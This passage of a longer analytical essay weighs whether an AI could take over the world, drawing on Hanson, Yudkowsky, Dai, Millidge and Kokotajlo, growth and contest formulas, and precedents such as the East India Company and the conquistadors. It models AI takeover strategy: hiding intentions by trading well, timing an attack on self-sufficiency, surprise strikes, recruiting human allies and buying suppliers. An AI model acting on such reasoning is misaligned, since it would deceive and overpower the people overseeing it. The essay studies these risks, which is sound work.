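The third step depends on how reliably an AI can give its delegates its own goals. If it can do this almost perfectly, its subagents will be a team in the economist's sense, and the step will be false. If it does this very badly, it has good reason not to create powerful subagents. As the earlier example of the generators showed, a biased delegate is worth having only when its bias is small compared with the centre's ignorance. The step is most plausible between these extremes, where delegates want something different from the AI but are still loyal enough to be useful. Human firms operate in this range, so they make the step seem natural.

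Subagents can become an economy only if their goals differ from one another's as well as from those of the AI at the top. Suppose an AI makes a thousand copies of a helper whose training went wrong. If the flawed goal doesn't refer to the helper itself, all thousand copies will pursue the same outcome. They could turn against the AI together, and outsiders would then face a single actor with a different goal.

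An AI's subagents would develop different goals if it trained them separately, gave them different work and let them accumulate years of experience. The AI could limit these differences by using exact copies, testing them and resetting them often, but it would lose some specialised skill and local knowledge. A defender of the third step therefore has to show that subagents loyal enough to act as one would be too unskilled to win.

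## Trading with the outside economy or doing the work in-house

Even an AI with perfectly loyal subagents would need things it couldn't make. AI developers today rely on other companies to manufacture their chips and generate most of their electricity. This reliance gives some support to the argument's fifth step, that the AI must compete with the world economy. How strongly it supports that step depends on what the AI would lose by not trading with outsiders and how soon it could supply itself.

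### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), Hanson argues that people who predict dramatic technological change tend to expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. Now a shop may sell goods from a distant factory, which gets its parts from other distant factories. Shipping goods this way lets each place specialise, and specialists who work near one another get much better at what they do. Hanson suspects that we still picture the future in terms of small, self-sufficient tribes.

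One of his examples is a space colony, which could exchange plenty of information with Earth but import only a tiny fraction of the materials it needs. Almost nobody wants a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica, even though it would be easier to build than one in space.

Another is a nanotechnology factory the size of a refrigerator that makes any product from a few simple chemicals. Hanson estimated that manufacturing took about 15% of economic output, of which the factories' own equipment took about 5%. Control over individual atoms would directly lower only the cost of the equipment. To replace the rest, the machine would also have to handle quality control, waste and errors by itself, which he thought would take far better AI than anyone had. That was a good reason for doubt in 1999, but it doesn't help the delegation argument, which assumes that such an AI exists.

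Hanson applies the same reasoning to a small group that suddenly outgrows the world. The group would need a technology it could keep improving without advances elsewhere, and he knew of none. Chips, for instance, get harder to improve with each generation, and the improvements continue partly because a richer world can spend more on them. He grants that small isolated units are becoming more capable, but small units that trade are improving too and remain far ahead.

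Hanson also grants that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible. For him, the question is whether people will think the benefits are worth the costs. An ordinary company gains little by making its own electricity at twice the market price, but an AI that expected people to switch it off might be willing to pay double. Hanson's essay therefore gives good reason to think that self-sufficiency is expensive, but less reason to think that the expense would deter an AI planning a takeover.

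### How much of its own progress a project makes

Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. In 2008 Hanson had suggested Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as a real-life candidate for UberTool, the imaginary company whose tools improve one another. Engelbart wanted to use computers to help people think better, including about computers themselves. Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

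One problem was that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work. Suppose he expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The true gain would be 2%, because the software couldn't help them think of better sentences.

The other problem was that nearly all the progress Engelbart relied on came from outside. If a company makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. More generally, if it makes a share s of its progress and improves that part by g, its overall progress speeds up by s × g.

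The share also matters for what Yudkowsky called a cascade, in which one improvement helps to produce the next. Suppose each improvement would lead to k more of the same size if a project did everything itself. If it makes only a share s of its progress, each improvement leads to about s × k more. When s × k is below 1, the cascade dies out after producing a total of 1/(1 − sk) times the original improvement. Above 1, it keeps growing. Here are some results when k is 1.5:

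| Share of progress made in-house | Overall gain from a 50% improvement | New improvements from each one | What happens to the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.015 | Dies out at 1.02 times the original |
| 10% | 5% | 0.15 | Dies out at 1.18 times the original |
| 50% | 25% | 0.75 | Dies out at 4 times the original |
| 70% | 35% | 1.05 | Keeps growing |
| 90% | 45% | 1.35 | Keeps growing |

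The change comes when a project does two-thirds of its own work. A project that did half would look like a successful company, and there might be little warning of what would happen if it took over a few more of its suppliers' jobs. But k would probably fall from 1.5, because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first.

The calculation also assumes that progress made in-house can add to progress made outside. If each new product has to wait for an outside part, the limit is stricter. Suppose a project spends 10% of its time waiting for suppliers and 90% on its own work. Even if it learns to do its own work instantly, it can become only ten times as fast.

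Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that dependence on outsiders slows a project trying to pull ahead, but disagreed about whether the dependence would last. Hanson expected projects to keep returning to trade because of the benefits of specialisation. Yudkowsky concluded that a project hoping for a runaway lead has to bring in-house as many of the processes that drive its progress as it can.

### Absorbing the supply chain

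In "Total Nano Domination", published the next day, Yudkowsky described a technology that might allow this. Advanced nanotechnology could build things out of individual atoms, so a factory could get its materials almost anywhere. If it could make solar cells, it could also supply its own energy. Yudkowsky guessed that nobody in 1950, including the Soviet Union, could have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back in time, because they would have had no chip factories to make more. But somebody who received a future nanofactory, along with designs for power generators and surveillance devices, might succeed.

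Yudkowsky didn't claim that nanotechnology would give its first inventor such an advantage. A machine might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from a supplier. If 25 countries were racing and sharing some of their results, they would all approach self-replication gradually, and the leader's rivals would still have nuclear missiles. Even the owner of a machine that could copy itself completely would have to design weapons or some other way to govern, and he thought this engineering would remain difficult after manufacturing became easy.

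Yudkowsky argued that races become less stable as the competitors absorb more of their supply chains, because they can put each discovery to use almost immediately. Today, a laboratory that improves a chip by 50% still has to wait for somebody to build a factory. He illustrated the argument with a scenario he said he didn't really believe, in which a team gets emulated human minds to do research on nanotechnology computers one day before its rivals. The emulations run at 10,000 times human speed, so an hour gives them more than a year to think. If they use that time to become ten times faster, the next hour gives them more than 11 years.

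In the comments, Hanson asked whether the team could make everything on-site with little loss of efficiency, and double its production in much less than a day. Yudkowsky answered that material production wasn't the point. He thought a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough to run a great many emulations. If he was right, a project could gain a large lead in research without first building a large economy, though it would still need to make things before its research could affect anyone.

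#### Automation and local production

The two men also discussed whether automation would make factories self-sufficient. Yudkowsky expected human operators to look after ever larger systems until some needed nobody, just as a computer chip works without anyone inside it. Hanson agreed with him that this would happen gradually, but pointed out that an automated factory can still import its parts. Different groups might each automate one kind of production and ship their products to one another.

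Yudkowsky replied that computing hadn't developed that way. Although sending information is extremely cheap and specialised processors can do many jobs faster, a typical computer did its hard calculations on its own general-purpose processors. He admitted this proved nothing. Hanson said that computing and manufacturing had each probably adapted well to current conditions, and nobody knew how future conditions would change them.

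Since then, computing has become more like Hanson's picture. People who use the largest AI models usually send their questions to a distant data centre full of specialised chips. But the companies that own those data centres have also brought more work in-house. Google, for example, designs many of its own AI chips. Computing has become more specialised, but the companies that own it have also grown, so the example doesn't clearly support either man.

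### Why firms do some things themselves

Coase's 1937 explanation of why firms exist also covers these choices. Buying from others has transaction costs, since a firm has to find a seller, agree on terms and make sure it gets what it paid for. Doing the work in-house has coordination costs, because managers have to decide who does what and keep track of the results. A firm grows until organising one more task in-house would cost as much as arranging it through the market.

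Suppose an AI company needs a cooling pump. A specialist can make one for 90, while the company would have to spend 100. Buying involves transaction costs of 15, and making the pump involves internal coordination costs of 10. AI might reduce either cost, or both, by 90%:

| | Cost of buying | Cost of making | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90 + 15 = 105 | 100 + 10 = 110 | Buy |
| Internal coordination gets cheaper | 90 + 15 = 105 | 100 + 1 = 101 | Make |
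| Transactions get cheaper | 90 + 1.5 = 91.5 | 100 + 10 = 110 | Buy |
| Both get cheaper | 90 + 1.5 = 91.5 | 100 + 1 = 101 | Buy |

When both costs are small, buying from the specialist is cheaper because the specialist is better at making pumps, which is Hanson's point about trade. The company could remove that advantage by learning to make pumps as cheaply as the specialist. An AI with hostile plans might make the pump itself even though that costs 9.5 more, because the specialist could ask awkward questions or stop selling.

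#### Wei Dai's case for much larger firms

The computer engineer Wei Dai expects coordination within companies to cost much less in the future. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), he argues that companies already have good reasons to grow, but their coordination costs rise faster than their number of employees. He then considers a company whose workers are all artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do roughly any mental work a human can. These workers all want what the chief executive wants. Like the firm of copies that Patel imagined, the company would avoid nearly all the costs of conflicting values, so it could grow far larger.

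One of the benefits Dai mentions arises when monopolies in different industries merge. Suppose one company makes a chip at a cost of 20, another resells it, and customers buy 100 − P chips at a price of P. If the companies are separate, the maker earns most by charging the reseller 60, and the reseller then earns most by charging customers 80. They sell 20 chips, and the maker earns 800 and the reseller 400. If they merge, their most profitable price is 60, at which they sell 40 chips and earn 1,600 together, so the owners and the customers both do better. Human companies can gain this way too, but eventually the costs of running a larger organisation outweigh the benefit.

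Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why it wouldn't be best for copies of one AGI to control everything. He thinks some countries may put all their productive resources under a single AGI and then outcompete the countries that don't. This would reverse the delegation argument's conclusion about unity. The AGI would delegate an enormous amount of work and win economically because its delegates acted as one.

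The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AGIs that share one person's aims, but raised several difficulties. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that he wanted something different. Explaining such a plan could take a lot of work even if everyone had identical aims. Shah also thought the argument wouldn't apply to a collection of AI services trained separately for different tasks, because the services might have conflicting aims.

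Dai answered that a huge company could run each division almost as a separate firm, an idea he credited to Hanson. The chief executive would step in only when the divisions could gain by working together. Shah worried that the divisions would no longer face competition from other firms, so nobody could identify the inefficient ones by seeing which failed. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts and closing divisions that lost money. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt companies more than poor communication does.

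They also disagreed about what would stop such a company from growing. Shah expected competition law to restrain it and was more worried about a government that gained power while its citizens lost control of it. Dai thought that countries with strict limits might fall behind those without them. Shah replied that, without a war, inefficient countries don't disappear as bankrupt firms do, so this pressure might be weak. Dai himself noted, as a reason for caution, that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets.

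Dai's argument suggests that an AI that depends on suppliers could buy them instead of trading with them or replacing them. If it could run a chip factory better than the present owners, it could offer more than the factory was worth to them. It would then control the machines long before it knew how to build them, though the factory's human staff could still resign or report what they saw, and a government could block the sale.

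### When trade gets cheaper too

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey how AI might affect the size of firms. They think many of the obstacles to unlimited growth come from human limitations. People communicate slowly and mostly dislike work, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and needn't be designed to avoid effort. A firm can also use the data its agents produce to improve one agent, then copy the improvement to the rest, so its costs may fall as it grows. Like Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, this suggests that AI could make firms larger.

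But AI could also make it much easier to deal with outsiders. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to reduce the cost of finding products and comparing prices. They also discuss agents that read one another's source code before deciding what to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both benefit from cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. If each player is a program that cooperates only when the other's code shows that it will do the same, they can cooperate even if they meet only once. Companies with such agents might trust an outsider almost as much as their own staff.

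By Coase's reasoning, this could break up large firms. A company might keep only the work it did best and hire a different specialist for each remaining task, sometimes for just a few minutes. An AI organised this way would depend heavily on outsiders, and the fifth step of the argument would apply to it. The outcome depends on whether the costs of trading with outsiders fall faster than the costs of coordinating work in-house, and we can't tell that from AI making communication cheaper alone.

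#### Millidge's answer

In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that technology tends to reduce both costs together. He observed that better communication hasn't replaced large firms with many tiny ones, and that firms and states have grown much larger. In his view, the payment itself is a small part of the cost of outsourcing. A client also has to explain the job and judge the result, which is easy for a standard product but hard for original research, where nobody can say in advance what success would look like. Employees are also easier to reassign when a project changes.

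Millidge considered what would happen if AI minds could share their contents quickly and even merge. They could specialise much more than people do, because each could get whatever else it needed from the others. He compared them to the cells in a body. A liver cell has given up the ability to live or reproduce on its own. The body as a whole is still self-sufficient, because it can find food, defend itself and reproduce.

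By the same logic, AI systems might each be unable to survive alone but together need nothing from anyone else. That would weaken Hanson's case, because the AIs could benefit from specialisation without trading with people. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a later LessWrong discussion of Hanson's essay, had similarly argued that a fast AI would find it easier to surround itself with copies than to bring people up to its speed, so interdependence wouldn't help people if they weren't part of it.

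Millidge went further and suggested that a mass of independent firms with almost no transaction costs would behave like one larger agent, with actions so closely correlated that it would make little difference whether one firm had absorbed the rest. But firms can act alike without being under common control, just as everyone on a street may open an umbrella at the same moment without being able to carry out a plan together. An economy can also be self-sufficient without anyone directing it, as the present world economy is.

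He called the argument speculative and said the minds might stay apart because they value their autonomy, form rival coalitions or have different weaknesses that others could exploit. Distance also limits how quickly they can coordinate. He assumed from the start that no singleton exists and that a few AIs haven't absorbed everything, so his argument describes many AIs that start as an economy and may end as something more unified, rather than a single AI that splits into an economy by delegating.

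### What an AI would still have to buy

Today's supply chain is far from this. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it prints their finest features with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Those machines contain parts from many specialised suppliers. AI chips also need very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Data centres get their power from the grid or their own generators, and manufacturers of large gas turbines and transformers often have long waiting lists.

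To replace these suppliers, an AI would have to build the factories and learn a great deal that isn't in any manual. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay about how governments might delay brain emulation, describes advanced chip factories as expensive, concentrated and vulnerable to states, though not to terrorists. A government that wanted to restrict an AI's growth could therefore start with a few sites.

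#### Progress without new chips

The AI might instead improve its own software, which wouldn't require a factory. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. If a laboratory uses four times as much computing as last year and its software becomes three times as efficient, its effective compute grows twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, the software accounts for about 44% of that growth. If the laboratory made all the software improvements itself, that would be a much larger in-house share than Yudkowsky's 1%.

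But the two parts may be hard to separate. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested many improvements to the early stage of training and found that most had small effects that didn't depend on scale. It attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to innovations that help more as the amount of computing grows, and estimates that improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed less than a tenth of the total gain at the 2025 frontier. A laboratory with no new chips might therefore make less software progress than its past record suggests.

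Researchers disagree about how far an AI could get with a fixed supply of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a standard economic model in which research needs both computing, C, and thinking, L. If the two matter equally at the start, the speed of research is

R = (½Cʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r),

where r describes how easily one can replace the other. Estimates for American manufacturing, where the inputs are machinery and labour, suggest an r of about −0.4. If C and L both start at 1, so does R. A hundredfold increase in thinking raises R to about 3.9. With unlimited thinking, the second term disappears and R can't exceed (½)^(−2.5), or about 5.7. In such a model, an AI that couldn't get more chips would speed up considerably and then stop speeding up. But manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, and the essay says there is no good estimate of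 r for AI.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that recent software progress has probably been faster than the growth in the number of researchers who produced it. If that relationship holds, the first AIs able to automate AI development completely could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. But laboratories were also getting more chips during the period studied. If those chips made many of the software improvements possible, the calculation overstates the researchers' contribution.

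### Dependence that an AI plans to end

Suppose an AI still needs its suppliers but hopes to replace them. How tightly they can hold it depends on what they sell:

| What it buys | If the supplier stopped selling | What the AI would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Most computers would stop once batteries and stored fuel ran out | Its own generators and fuel, or solar panels and batteries |
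| Chips and memory | It could keep using those it had, but couldn't easily expand | Chip factories, their machines and very pure materials |
| Repairs and spare parts | Cooling and other equipment would gradually fail | Robots and workshops |

Chip suppliers have less power over an AI that already has many chips. If 10% of its chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years. The AI would therefore have several years after an embargo began to build a replacement chip industry, as long as it still had electricity. A government that wanted to stop it quickly would have to cut the power or seize the machines.

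An AI that expects to become independent also has a reason to be a good customer until then. It would place large orders and pay promptly, and its suppliers, who would be profiting, would have a reason not to ask many questions. So we could infer little from peaceful trade about what the AI planned to do once it no longer needed to trade.

The AI's dependence on others would still give people time if it expected to survive until it was self-sufficient. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of a successful takeover now, and would have a 90% chance after spending five years making itself self-sufficient. If it is confident of surviving those five years undetected, it will do better to wait, and people could use the delay to study it or improve their defences. But if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that people will leave it running that long, waiting gives it a 9% chance of success, so it would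 do better to attack immediately.

States have responded to dependence in both ways. Before the First World War, Germany imported nitrates from Chile to make fertiliser and explosives. When the British blockade cut off the supply, Germany expanded the new industrial process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and kept fighting for four years. Japan imported most of its oil from the United States until the American embargo of 1941. With no comparable substitute and shrinking reserves, it went to war within months to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

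## Outcompeting the world economy or defeating it

Japan captured those oilfields within about three months, but by 1945 it had lost the war to a coalition led by the United States, whose economy was roughly five times the size of Japan's. Outcomes like this make the fifth step of the argument attractive. The side that can build more ships and aircraft usually wins a long war, so an AI with a tiny share of the world's output would seem to need to outgrow everyone else first. But Japan's early victories show that a smaller economy can capture a lot of territory before a larger one has mobilised. An AI's output would matter much less if its first moves could decide the conflict, which Japan's did not.

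### How long it would take to outgrow the world

Suppose an AI produces a share s of the world's output. Its output grows at a continuous rate g, and everyone else's grows at a rate w. The AI produces half of the total once s × exp(gt) equals (1 − s) × exp(wt), which happens after

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (g − w) years.

An AI that starts with 0.1% of world output, roughly what Ecuador produces, has 1/999 of what everyone else has, and the logarithm of 999 is about 6.9. If its output doubles every year, g is about 0.69. If the rest of the world grows by 3% a year, w is about 0.03. Dividing 6.9 by 0.66 gives 10.4 years. Here are the results for other starting points and growth rates:

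| Growth of the AI's output | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 70 years | 105 years | 175 years |
| 30% a year | 20 years | 30 years | 49 years |
| Doubles every year | 6.9 years | 10.4 years | 17.3 years |
| Doubles every month | 7 months | 10 months | 17 months |

If an AI doubles its output every year, starting a hundred times smaller delays it by only about seven years in outgrowing the world economy. Its growth rate therefore matters much more than the world's size, which Hanson emphasised. The growth rate was also what he doubted most. In "Stuck In Throat", one of the 2008 posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he wrote that the hardest part of Yudkowsky's view to believe was that an AI might double its abilities in an hour, far faster than other teams could react. Output would probably grow more slowly than ability, because factories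 take time to build.

The formula leaves out most of what would make this difficult. In the case that takes 10.4 years, the AI's output must grow about 1,360-fold without running short of ore, electricity or machines. The fastest-growing large economies in history have taken about seven years to double.

The formula also assumes that nobody copies the AI's methods. If imitation let the rest of the world grow by 50% a year, the AI would need 24 years to catch up instead of 10.4, and it would never catch up if the rest of the world matched its growth. Governments might also intervene. An AI whose output doubled every year would produce less than 3% of world output after five years and about 17% after eight, so other people would have years to tax, restrict or attack it, but only months if its output doubled every month.

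#### When growth depends on size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), growth speeds up as output rises, because AI would let an economy turn its output into more workers. An economy that starts with output Y₀ then has

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

which means that its growth rate at any moment is k times its size. Suppose two trading blocs start at 60 and 40. By the time the formula sends the larger one's output to infinity, the smaller one has only tripled, to 120. Real output can't become infinite, but the larger bloc could come to produce nearly everything before physical limits slowed it down.

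Outcompeting the world economy would allow a country to dominate the world without attacking anyone. But it would first need more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Forethought thinks AI might raise the leading country's share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. Such a country could then stop trading with the others and still have more than half of world output, even if the break cut every country's output to a third.

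By the same formula, an AI project that starts with 0.1% and has the same k as everyone else would grow at 1/999 of their rate. It would need a k about a thousand times theirs to keep pace at the start. This is a mathematical version of Hanson's point that large cities grow because they are already large.

Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AIs might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, but the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader, and doesn't consider whether the leader might use force itself.

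### Winning with fewer resources

Economists who study conflict use formulas called contest functions to relate the resources each side commits to its chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in a survey that these formulas also describe sports and lobbying. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses a well-known one that he credits to the economist Gordon Tullock. If the two sides commit resources C₁ and C₂, their chances of winning, p₁ and p₂, satisfy

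p₁/p₂ = (C₁/C₂)ᵐ.

The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage in resources improves the odds. When m is 1, a side with twice the resources has odds of 2 to 1, and when m is 2, it has odds of 4 to 1. Hirshleifer adds that one could multiply each side's resources by a coefficient for how effectively it uses them. If the first side's coefficient is a times the second's, the odds become (aC₁/C₂)ᵐ.

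| The smaller side has a tenth of its rival's resources and is | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally effective | 9% | 1% |
| 20 times as effective | 67% | 80% |

In the bottom row, the smaller side has twice its rival's effective force, so a higher m now helps it. Under the formula, a side does better when it has more effective force, and output is only one part of that force.

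Combined with the growth calculation, this implies that an AI that starts at 0.1% of world output, doubles every year and is 20 times as effective has an even chance against the whole world after 5.9 years, when it produces just under 5% of output. It would take 10.4 years to produce half. In general, being *a* times as effective shortens the wait by ln(*a*)/(*g* − *w*) years.

The formula also counts only the resources each side commits, which may be far less than it has. Governments spend about 2.5% of world output on their armed forces. If an AI put its entire 0.1% of world output into a surprise attack, it would face 25 times its own resources. If it were also 20 times as effective, it would have a 44% chance of winning with m = 1. But if the world had time to mobilise 40% of its output, roughly what the United States did in the Second World War, the AI's chance would fall to about 5%.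 Surprise would therefore help the AI more than several years of growth.

The figure of 20 is only an illustration, and nobody knows what the true number would be. An AI might be thousands of times as effective as people at breaking into computers and less effective at holding a city. The formula also assumes that one contest settles everything. Hirshleifer thinks it suits battles on open ground where both sides are well informed. Where there are refuges, poor information and tired winners, he prefers a formula based on the difference between the two sides' resources:

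p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C₂ − C₁)]).

Here k measures how much a given difference matters. Under this formula, even a side that commits nothing keeps some chance of success, or some share of what is at stake. This may better describe an attempt to control a whole planet, where an AI could defeat every army and still have people holding out in places it couldn't easily reach.

The argument's conclusion therefore requires not only that the world economy is larger, but also that an AI couldn't be much more effective than its opponents, or couldn't act before they mobilised.

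### A trading company that conquered Bengal

The East India Company had nearly every feature that should, according to the delegation argument, keep an organisation peaceful. Letters from its directors in London took about six months to reach India, so the directors had to leave most decisions to employees there. These employees had goals of their own. They traded privately, accepted large presents from local rulers and sometimes ruined the Company's business to enrich themselves. The Company also depended on outsiders for nearly everything it sold. Its directors generally preferred trade to war because wars were expensive.

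In 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's forces in Bengal, conspired with Mir Jafar, a general in the army of Bengal's ruler, and with some of the region's leading bankers. At the Battle of Plassey, about 3,000 of Clive's men faced perhaps 50,000 of the ruler's, but Mir Jafar kept much of the ruler's army out of the fighting. Mir Jafar became ruler, and the Company received about £2.5 million. Clive himself took £234,000. In 1765 the Company acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which it used to pay for more soldiers. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian.

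The Company took control of Bengal, which had one of the largest textile industries in the world, without ever outproducing it. Its agency problems probably made it more violent, since an officer could make his fortune from a war that the shareholders would have to pay for. By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy and needed help from the British government. So its employees' separate goals cost its owners a great deal but did not protect the people of Bengal.

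The Company did have advantages that an AI might lack. The Royal Navy and some of the king's regiments fought alongside it, and the Mughal Empire, which had once ruled most of India, was already breaking up. But the Company didn't have to make anything more cheaply than its opponents to benefit from these advantages.

#### Markets under one command

An organisation that uses prices internally can also fight as a unit, as the United States did in the Second World War. American carmakers turned to making tanks in 1942, and from 1943 the government decided how much steel, copper and aluminium each war programme would get. Managers still looked for cheaper parts and workers still earned wages, while the president and his commanders chose whom to fight and where. The country built about 300,000 military aircraft this way.

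An AI could use the same combination, with prices to find the best subagent for each job and orders to set the goals those jobs serve. The American example is weaker evidence about whether an AI could take its opponents by surprise, because the government did most of its mobilising in public, after Japan had attacked, and could rely on courts, taxes and widespread support for the war. An AI preparing in secret would have none of these, though it might own all the factories it used.

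### The conquistadors

Small forces have also overcome much larger societies. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three cases from the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people. Cortés took its emperor hostage, then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital with heavy losses, but he returned in 1521 and captured it. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had taken important ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, sometimes from enemies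 with more cannons.

Kokotajlo thinks these men had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. He suspects experience also mattered. The Spanish and Portuguese had already dealt with many unfamiliar societies, while the Incas had never met anyone like Pizarro. He infers that an AI might take over with much smaller advantages than people usually imagine.

He was also astonished by how disunited the conquerors were. Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves before they had finished conquering Peru, which shows that a group with separate goals can still conquer others.

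#### Allies and disease

One objection is that the Spaniards didn't do most of the fighting. Cortés's final army had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of whom hated Aztec rule, so it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered Mexico.

Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* treats these alliances as central and describes a military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. A small force wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next, so it never has to be stronger than all of its opponents at once. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled their former allies too. For much of this time, they left local rulers in place and took the tribute those rulers already collected.

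An AI could similarly offer to help one government or faction against its enemies. The AI would then depend heavily on outsiders, but they would support it in order to win, even if it sold them nothing cheaper than anyone else did.

The other objection is that disease helped the conquistadors. Smallpox killed enormous numbers of people in Mexico, and Peru had already suffered an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had fled it, and that it killed his allies as well. Afonso had no help from disease, but he also attempted much less, since he wanted ports and not whole empires. The two conquests that most resemble a takeover both happened amid an epidemic, and an empire that loses many of its commanders may lose most of its ability to organise a defence. So it may be safer to conclude that a small force can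 win when its opponents are already in chaos, though an AI might be able to cause some of that chaos itself.

The historical examples may also suffer from selection bias, because we remember conquerors who succeeded. Kokotajlo answers that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell, though he thinks perhaps a dozen other expeditions found little and starved. But nobody has conquered the whole world. A participant in the discussion of his talk estimated that large premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongols greatly exceeded this and then split within a generation. AI copies that could communicate instantly and didn't have to choose an heir might hold an empire together more easily.

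These conquests are less of a problem for Hanson than for the delegation argument. In 2008 he wrote that small teams had sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, but he couldn't recall a case in which they had done so by rapidly improving a set of tools that improved one another. The conquistadors used ships and weapons that Europe had developed over centuries.

### Whether an AI would get far enough ahead

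Much therefore depends on whether one AI project could gain a large technological lead. In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed conditions that widen or narrow the gaps between competitors. Leaks and shared standards help others catch up. So does trade in parts, because some of the winner's gains go to its suppliers. A competitor is more likely to pull away if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if it can easily seize and defend something valuable. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, while the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information having become much easier to copy.

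Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson's list but added some factors, including the chance that an AI might take over badly defended computers and then keep other AIs out of them. He later distinguished three possible technological landscapes:

1. **Smooth.** Nobody can take everything, even if competitors keep their discoveries to themselves.
2. **Steep.** One competitor will come to dominate if they all keep their discoveries to themselves, but not if they share them.
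3. **Cliffs.** Even if everyone shares, someone will eventually make a discovery that gives it the option of taking over.

He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second landscape and AI in the third. Hanson answered that he had yet to see a good argument for placing AI there. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he said that most innovation consists of many small steps. For example, the best locomotive available at each date improved fairly smoothly over time, with a few modest jumps. He didn't rule out a sudden local takeoff, but he thought people overestimated its probability. However, locomotives couldn't help design better locomotives, while AI might help design better AI, so the locomotive record is weak evidence about AI progress.

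Kokotajlo once thought a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress was gradual. A technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough for this since the industrial revolution. He reasoned that if progress became 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and that companies often have such leads. He withdrew a key part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021).

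He confused the number of secret ideas a project has with the time its rivals need to catch up. If a project knows 300 things that its rivals don't, and they discover 100 things a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone becomes ten times as fast, the rivals discover 1,000 things a year, and the same 300 secrets give the project a lead of less than four months. A leader that made all of its own discoveries could add secrets fast enough to keep its lead. But if 90% of its progress comes from ideas that everyone can use, its lead in time will shrink sharply. This supports Hanson's view that shared innovation keeps competitors close together.

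Kokotajlo still thought one company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the research that mattered strategically. He imagined the company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and trickery rather than war. Paul Christiano, who had been more sceptical, agreed that a major country could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

Leaks might also become rarer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AIs do all the sensitive research, no human employee will know the secrets well enough to leak them. The commenter concludes that even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This assumes that the AIs themselves wouldn't leak.

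### Trading for 10 or taking over for 1,000

An AI that is able to take over doesn't necessarily have a reason to. In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argued that people can describe any important new technology as a war, since some gain from it more than others and some lose. Believing in a total war can bring one about, because a group that thinks its rivals want total victory will share nothing and tolerate little internal dissent, and the others may then have to do the same.

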